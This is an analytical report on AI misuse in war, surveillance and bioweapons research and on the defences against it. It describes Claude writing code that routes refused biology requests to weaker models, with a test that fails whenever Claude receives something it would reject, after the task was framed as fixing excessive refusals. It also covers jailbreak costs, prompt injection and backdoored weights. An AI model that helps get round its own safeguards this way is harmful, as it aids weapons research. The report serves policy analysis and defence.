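The evidence for the ISTAR part of the argument is much stronger than it was in 2024. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to work out which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical sample had about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

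Anthropic gave models 6,000 outdoor and other everyday photographs and asked where each one was taken, without any search tools. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres. The best human players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 kilometres, though they play with different pictures. Kimi K3's median error was 385 kilometres, but it placed 16.7 per cent of the photographs within one kilometre. At that rate, someone who downloaded the model could locate about one in six of the pictures that a unit's soldiers post online to within a kilometre, although photographs from a trench would probably be harder to place than everyday ones.

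A further test found that models can estimate where people live without having memorised it. This undermines the proposal by Khlaaf and colleagues that developers remove personal data from training data because it links commercial information to automated target lists. Anthropic asked models to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from one week of old, anonymised posts, and the best models had a median error of about 20 kilometres. When the researchers gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users, without their posts, every model did about as badly as always guessing New York, or worse. This showed that the models had worked out the locations from the posts.

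Removing personal data from training would therefore do little to stop this kind of targeting, just as it would not have stopped the Iranian handbooks, which drew on public websites. It could still help protect people whose details appear often enough for a model to memorise them, such as a well-known general. The test used pseudonyms, so it does not measure the risk from memorised details.

Anthropic's results are also limited as evidence about war. The social media accounts were artificial, and the location tests mostly concerned people in cities. None of the tests required a model to follow a moving unit through open country in real time, which Anthropic leaves to future research.

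### Military systems that inherit civilian weaknesses

Khlaaf and colleagues argue with good reason that commercial models bring new weaknesses into military systems. Data poisoning and prompt injection threaten military systems as much as civilian ones, and intelligence analysis relies heavily on material written by outsiders. For example, if an army uses an agent to summarise enemy posts, the enemy writes part of the agent's input.

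A purpose-built military model may not be safer than a commercial one, because it would also learn from data that an enemy might have planted, and far fewer people would test it. A commercial model can run on a classified network with no internet connection, which prevents the supplier or an outsider from reaching it directly. But isolation does not remove a backdoor already in the weights, and someone still has to bring intelligence into the network for the model to read.

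### The case for using AI, and for fearing the worst weapons most

Supporters of military AI argue that refusing it has drawbacks too. Georgetown's CSET reported in 2024 that an American army unit using the Maven targeting system needed about 20 people for work that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. A country that still assigns 2,000 people to this work has fewer for everything else, and an enemy with faster analysis can strike first. Ukraine uses software in its drones because jamming would otherwise make many of them miss. People also make targeting mistakes, and armies hit the wrong buildings long before AI.

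Commercial developers spend far more on their models than most defence ministries could. A ministry that insulated itself completely from commercial models, as Khlaaf and colleagues suggest it may have to, would probably end up with a weaker model.

A separate argument for giving priority to catastrophic weapons is based on expected deaths. A one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people has the same expected death toll as a war that kills 10,000 people every year. But if the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. Nobody can measure such small chances well, so the result depends heavily on a guess about the probability.

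The AI-assisted development of such weapons is less hypothetical now than when Khlaaf and colleagues described it that way. Basu describes researchers with a state-backed grant who wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to make it spread more easily or evade immune defences. The work was for a military research institute. Claude refused the most sensitive requests, but the platform the researchers were using passed those requests to another company's model, which had weaker safeguards. The case shows that people working for armed forces ask AI for such help, though it is not evidence of a coming catastrophe, because chikungunya seldom kills.

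Governments can often address both biological misuse and intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR) without choosing between them. For example, a government can screen orders for dangerous biological material and also tell sailors to stop captioning photographs. But both concerns need time from the few people who can test models. The stronger case is for giving ISTAR more of that time than it had in 2024, because most of the observed military use is there.

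### Misuse by one's own side

A government can itself misuse AI to violate rights or to kill people it should not, though defence planners usually think of misuse as something an enemy does. Khlaaf and colleagues give the example of Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza that is not a general-purpose model. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, or up to 3,700 people, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

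Accepting a known error rate does not clearly meet the definition of misuse, because the officers did not want to hit the wrong people. But a commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong, and allows 20 seconds to check each name, has chosen how many innocent people to put at risk.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over how the department could use Anthropic's model Claude, which it had been using on classified networks. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required new contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

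Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that the law had not kept up with what AI can infer from data that agencies can legally buy. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

Both positions have some force. Elected governments answer to voters and courts, while Anthropic answers to its owners, and soldiers cannot have a supplier veto an operation partway through. But "lawful" permits more than many people expect. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not always require a person to approve each target. A supplier may also refuse to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to fail.

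On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Those rulings did not settle whether the label was legal or who sets the limits.

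### Maven and the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. Maven, a system supplied by the data company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and process targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, which Newsweek published in November, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

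One strike in the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains disputed. Palantir has responded that there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

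Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Anthropic's exceptions would not have prevented the strike, because the company objected to weapons that act without human approval, and people approved these targets.

The critics could be right about the campaign even if Palantir is right about its software. If a database lists a school as a military building, a system that works perfectly will still pass on the mistake. A small staff that prepares ten targets a day may notice that a satellite picture is old. If the same staff has to approve hundreds, they have less time to check each one, and a tidy entry on a screen may seem more certain than the evidence behind it.

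On the facts reported so far, the strike was an error or negligence rather than misuse, since there is no sign that anyone meant to hit a school. It still matters to planners, who need to count how many targets someone has properly checked as well as how many a faster system produces.

### Assessing the threat

A threat assessment should record what a group has done. The Iranian user produced a document, the Russian developers wrote software, and the Yemeni team fired a rocket that apparently failed. None had a proven new weapon. If an analyst labels all three "AI-enabled capability", a ministry may buy defences against something that does not exist yet and neglect a simpler danger.

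Each estimate also needs an expiry date. An assessment of what a small group can do with AI in December 2026 will be out of date once an open-weight model matches today's best closed ones. For each threat, planners can prepare by asking which step AI cannot yet do and what evidence would show that that step had become easier. For missiles, that evidence is mostly parts, workshops and test flights.

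A model can also mislead the analysts. *AI and International Security* (2023), by Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons among the dangers of military AI. If two rival governments rely on software to spot preparations for an attack, a false alarm could lead one government to make real preparations that set off the other's alarm.

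### Protecting forces, data and suppliers

A unit can find out what it reveals by having its own staff compile a handbook on it from public sources, using the kind of model an enemy could download. It can then remove captions, vary routines and correct the websites it controls. In Anthropic's Twitter test, at least one model reliably placed 135 of the 1,697 users within a kilometre of home. Of those, 95 had mentioned something obvious, such as a street, a campus building or a named venue. Soldiers can start by learning to leave out such details. Another 17 users revealed where they lived through dialect, local events or sports teams, which are much harder to avoid.

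Dull paint, camouflage and decoys may also remain useful for a while. They defeated nearly every model in the drone simulation and cost little compared with a missile-defence system. Planners should not count on them to work for the life of a vehicle, because the models are improving and a skilled engineer can add capabilities the models lack.

Small suppliers need protection as much as the forces do. The Russian espionage group that rebuilt its malware until antivirus software missed it also targeted the makers of Ukraine's drones. Anthropic reports that the group copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days taking the system apart, and learned which suppliers the system depended on and details of an unannounced product. The group also broke into camera-streaming services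 and gained access to live pictures. Spies can steal military technology from a small company even when the ministry's network is secure. Universities need protection too, because spies might steal their unpublished research.

### Checking models and the companies that supply them

The UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on managing AI risks is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), whose first part came out in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry and requires teams to manage risks from planning until a system is withdrawn. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. These requirements suit general-purpose models because a supplier's update can change how a model behaves after the ministry has approved it. The responsible officer can then decide whether to retest the model.

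American policy puts more weight on speed. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 calls for the latest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A month may be enough to check how well a model translates or summarises, but it is very little time to look for a backdoor.

A buyer should ask where a model's weights and training data came from, who can change its instructions, and whether the supplier can switch it off. These questions apply to free models too. Chinese military researchers who adapted Meta's Llama got a useful base without needing Meta's permission, but they had to trust weights that an American company had trained.

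Allies face a further problem if they all buy the same product. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, about six months after setting out its requirements. A common system makes it easier to share intelligence, but a single flaw, poisoned source or dispute with the supplier could affect many countries at once. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 includes reliability and traceability among its principles for responsible use. These would require allies to be able to find out why the system recommended a target.

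### Working without AI

The order against Anthropic showed that an armed force can lose access to a model because of politics, as well as through jamming or sabotage. Six months is ample time to replace a model in peacetime, but it is a long time during a war. If 20 people using Maven do the work of 2,000, a headquarters that loses Maven cannot quickly bring back the other 1,980.

Keeping all 2,000 staff would cancel the benefit of the system. A more realistic plan is to decide which tasks must continue without AI, keep enough trained staff for those, and accept fewer targets a day. Staff also need unannounced practice with the system switched off, because people lose skills they never use. If they choose different targets without the software during these exercises, someone can also examine which choice was better.

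A backup model from a second supplier helps if the first supplier withdraws or goes bankrupt. It helps less if power and communications fail, or if the intelligence reports have been poisoned, since both models would rely on them.

### Warning from AI companies

Basu writes that leading AI companies are becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies". A satellite might have detected the launch in Yemen, but Anthropic could see that the people who carried out the test were disappointed and what they thought had gone wrong. Anthropic could also see the Russian drone project before there was anything to photograph, when the project was still mostly software.

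Warnings from AI companies have large gaps, since the most careful users may split their work between several companies' products or run an open model on their own computers. Publication is also slow. Anthropic's September report includes operations that the company had stopped as early as December, although it says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. Planners need private warnings within days, with an honest statement of how sure the company is, and a government contact who can assess them alongside other intelligence.

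They also have to take the companies' interests into account. A developer gains from appearing vigilant, but may be slower to report a case that makes its safeguards look weak. The company that reported the Yemeni missiles was in court with the department that would have to defend against them. If a government punishes a supplier in one dispute, other suppliers may be less willing to volunteer bad news.

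Ordinary customers also have an interest in what companies report. Eight of the nine accounts in the Russian case did only legitimate freelance work, and a search for missile engineers will also turn up students, hobbyists and people who build weather rockets. If companies pass every suspicious conversation to the government, they create the kind of mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. A narrower rule would require companies to report signs of an actual weapons project, such as repeated work on guidance together with plans for a strike, and the government would need a court order to demand the rest of a customer's records.

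## Which defences work at which level?

An AI company that notices a weapons project can also refuse the requests, watch the account more closely or shut it down. None of this affects someone who has downloaded a model, read a paper or bought a file, so other defences have to act earlier or protect the likely victims directly.

### Refusals and filters

Several developers back up a model's trained refusals with filters that screen requests and answers. An attacker then needs a jailbreak. The most useful kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests.

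The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but that some systems had become harder to jailbreak. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. A novice would probably need much longer, and a long attack gives the provider more time to notice it.

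Progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the expert effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI found that differences in models' capability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack, and concluded that the amount of work a company put into its defences mattered most. Hours of expert effort may become a less useful measure, since AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated attacks on the best-defended systems.

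In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. A skilled attacker might spend less, because the estimates assume a low-effort attacker.

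### Monitoring, identity checks and bans

A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss harm that is spread over thousands. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human, but over two weeks in April 2026 these personas talked to at least 25,000 of them. The instructions looked like ordinary role play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. To recognise such a scheme, a provider has to compare accounts and look at how the customer uses the model.

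Monitoring that compares conversations fails when the provider hasn't stored any. Some customers pay for "zero data retention", which means the provider keeps no copy of their conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but someone with a weapons project would also want it, to avoid detection.

Identity checks help with requests that could serve a good or bad purpose. A provider can ask who a customer is and where they work, then give verified customers abilities it withholds from others. Anthropic now thinks this is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology abilities, because a filter cannot determine a user's intent from a technical question. Checks are weaker against stolen keys, false identities and resellers, and they cannot reveal what an employer plans to do with an honest scientist's work.

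Anyone who has prepared for a ban can easily get round it. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. A ban is more effective if the provider tells other companies what to look for, such as shared internet addresses or payment details. The studio behind the dating apps used several companies' models for different jobs, so Anthropic passed its findings to the other providers. Sharing works only among companies that cooperate. The Citizen Lab researchers want comparable public reports, which would help outsiders see which companies do.

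### Staged release and protected weights

A developer can also give a new model to a few trusted organisations before releasing it more widely. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models. By September 2026 it had seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although Chinese companies were distilling its public models on a large scale. This suggests that restricting access works against distillation, at least while the group of users is small.

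Staged release also gives the developer time to fix mistakes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a jailbreak that affected its cybersecurity safeguards. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the problem.

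All of this depends on keeping the weights secret. RAND's report on securing weights defines five security levels, according to the attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a modest effort |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

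In 2024, RAND considered level 5 out of reach and expected companies to need government help to achieve it. Useful measures at the lower levels include keeping few copies of the model's weights, limiting which employees can read them and capping how much data can leave the machines that hold them. A thief who smuggled out 10 gigabytes a day would need 140 days to copy a 1.4-terabyte model like Kimi K3. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well such measures work, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. The measures do not protect against distillation, and they matter less once an open-weight model can do the same things.

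### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model's weights. A developer can instead remove the relevant documents from the training data, so that the model never learns from them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document containing at least two words from a list of biological terms. The strictest version of the filter dropped all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training data. In another version, a small model read some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

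The researchers then tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps (adjustments of the weights) of such training, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000. Fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia also left them unaffected, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

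Filtering did not help when the question included a summary of a paper that contained the answer, because a filtered model could use the summary as well as an unfiltered one. Circuit breaking did help, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. A novice, however, may need the model to explain it.

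The tests used multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to biological weapons, so they do not show what a filtered model could help someone do in a laboratory. The models were also small. Filtering suits only subjects whose dangerous information appears in fairly few documents. A developer could hardly remove the ability to write malware without removing much of the ability to program, and an influence operation needs only ordinary writing from a model.

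### Export controls on methods

Methods can be assessed for risk before publication, and governments can also restrict them through export controls, which require a licence to send certain technology abroad. These controls can cover unpublished code, designs and technical help, but generally not published research.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted models with published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

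China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of core technology for models trained on key sensitive national data. Public consultation was due to end on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, ahead of the final rules.

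The proposal exempts anything public through academic papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. It also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. So a foreign criminal could still use a Chinese chatbot or download a Chinese model that is already available. The controls would mainly stop companies from transferring unpublished technology, which may protect China's lead in some areas more than it protects victims of misuse.

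Limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models could have a larger effect. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed such a limit. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so it could slow the spread of new ones, including to people with legitimate uses for them.

### Tracing training data and limiting sales of personal data

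Filters let much false content into training data, but provenance records can help a developer find it later. The records list each document's source, collection date and digital fingerprint, so if a website turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find everything that came from it. But the records cannot undo the training, so the developer may have to retrain an expensive model or accept the risk. Developers can also block known sources, as TildeOpen's makers did with Pravda sites, but this works only until the network registers new addresses.

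A picture or recording can carry a provenance record too. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or image generator attaches a signed record of how it made the file. This would make it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. But a forger can remove the record from an AI-made picture, and most genuine files have none, so a missing record proves little.

The most direct defence for personal data is to restrict its sale. A US Justice Department rule implementing a 2024 executive order took effect in April 2025. It bars American companies from selling large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies with specified links to them. The rule covers, for example, precise location data from more than 1,000 devices and health records of more than 10,000 people. It applies even if names have been removed,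 which is sensible because buyers can easily put them back.

The rule also partly closes the gap that Khlaaf and colleagues noticed in the order. In one of its examples, selling access to a chatbot that can reproduce bulk personal data counts as selling the data. An American broker that sells to any other foreign buyer must make the buyer promise not to resell to the listed countries, but that promise is hard to enforce abroad. The rule does not affect data that thieves have already leaked or stop American agencies from buying records about Americans.

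### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act applies to several levels at once, because it regulates both what people do with AI and how developers make it. Its outright bans cover three practices that resemble cases of surveillance and discrimination:

- Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A city could not refuse someone housing because an AI system had marked them down for unpaid parking fines.
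- The ban on biometric sorting covers systems that use people's faces or bodies to infer their race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexuality. It would probably forbid a "Uyghur alarm" in a European shop, though it has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric data, including in some police work.
- Companies may not collect facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build face-recognition databases. This ban does not cover an agent that identifies anonymous writers from their posts, although data-protection law may.

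The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The same duties apply to developers of open-weight models above the threshold, although they cannot report misuse they don't see.

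The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs it. If a European intelligence service built its own Lakana 360 for national security, the Act would not prohibit it, though human rights law still could. The Act does cover AI used in ordinary police work. It does not prohibit a European company from selling a banned kind of system abroad.

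In July 2026, the EU delayed parts of the Act. According to Cooley, a law firm, the changes came into force on 27 July. The timetable is now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can fine developers of these models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for making intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
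| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, confirms the two dates for high-risk systems and the date of the new bans. The delay gives employers 16 more months to meet the Act's requirements for hiring tools. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the changes widen the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. This could help auditors compare how a system treats different ethnic groups.

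### When a refusal sends the user elsewhere

Blocking one route to misuse may only move people to another, which criminologists call displacement. The clearest example is a platform that sent military-linked virus research to another company's model when Claude would refuse to help. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and its developers built the fallback so that these customers would not be refused. Anthropic discovered the platform in May 2026, after one of its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application.

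Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that hid the users' location, and told governments and the other AI companies involved. The operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if Claude received a request it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developers described the task as fixing excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

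Céline Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not say which other model received the requests or whether it answered them. The case therefore shows that a refusal can lead people to take a request to another model, but not that the researchers got the help they wanted.

Displacing misuse to another tool can still reduce harm if that tool is less capable. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models left another virus researcher with only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them, but Anthropic estimates that they gave mostly clerical help, and far less help than a stronger model could have given.

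An invented example shows why the weakest available product matters so much. Suppose 1,000 people ask company A's chatbot for help with something harmful. Of those it refuses, 60 per cent try company B's equally capable chatbot, and the rest give up:

| Refusal rates | Helped by A | Helped by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses 99%, B refuses 20% | 10 | 475 | 485 |
| A improves to 99.9% | 1 | 480 | 481 |
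| B improves to 90% instead | 10 | 59 | 69 |

Company A can cut its own failures by 90% and hardly change the total. Raising Company B's standard prevents far more harm, which is why FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all leading models. The standard includes only defences that some developers already use, but no company has to adopt it. Gounder reports that, according to Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, no US government policy requires such models to be evaluated for biological risks.

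Even a common standard would not reach someone who downloads an open-weight model. Defences differ in how well they survive each kind of move:

| Defence | If the user switches to another company | If the user runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Only if the other company's are as strong | No, the user can remove them |
| Bans and shared warnings | Only if the other company acts on them | No |
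| Filtered training data | Only if the other developer filtered too | Partly, until the user supplies the missing text |
| Limits on selling personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Repaired software and screened orders for dangerous materials | Yes | Yes |

The defences in the last two rows still work because they do not depend on which model the attacker uses. A company that has fixed a flaw is safe from every agent that tries to exploit it, and a supplier can refuse to ship a controlled ingredient whoever wrote the order. These defences take time to put in place, and the weaker ones can provide that time. AISI calls the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it cheaply an "adaptation buffer". A few months of protection from refusals and secret weights is worthwhile mainly if people use them to repair software.

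### The cost to everyone else

Defences that cannot detect a user's intentions also restrict legitimate users. Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said in its September report that it could not determine whether the research it stopped was legitimate, and that it had chosen caution because missing a real threat could be so serious. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the viruses and other disease agents in Anthropic's cases are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The researchers who evaded Anthropic's regional limits may have wanted only the same tools as their American colleagues.

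This leaves private companies to decide which science is too dangerous. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who objects to companies making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. A law could set the limits instead, but it would change more slowly than the models.

Identity checks and monitoring reduce users' privacy. An exiled journalist, for example, may have more reason than most to stay anonymous, and her government would like to steal the passport details and conversations that a provider stores. Providers could limit this harm by asking for identification only when users want access to the most dangerous abilities, and by deleting ordinary conversations sooner.

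Controls on weights and methods reduce openness the most, because they apply to everyone. Filtering training data is less restrictive in one respect, since a developer can still publish the model and people can still run it privately. But it removes knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for closed models, in which the developer could leave the dangerous material out of the weights and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users can search.
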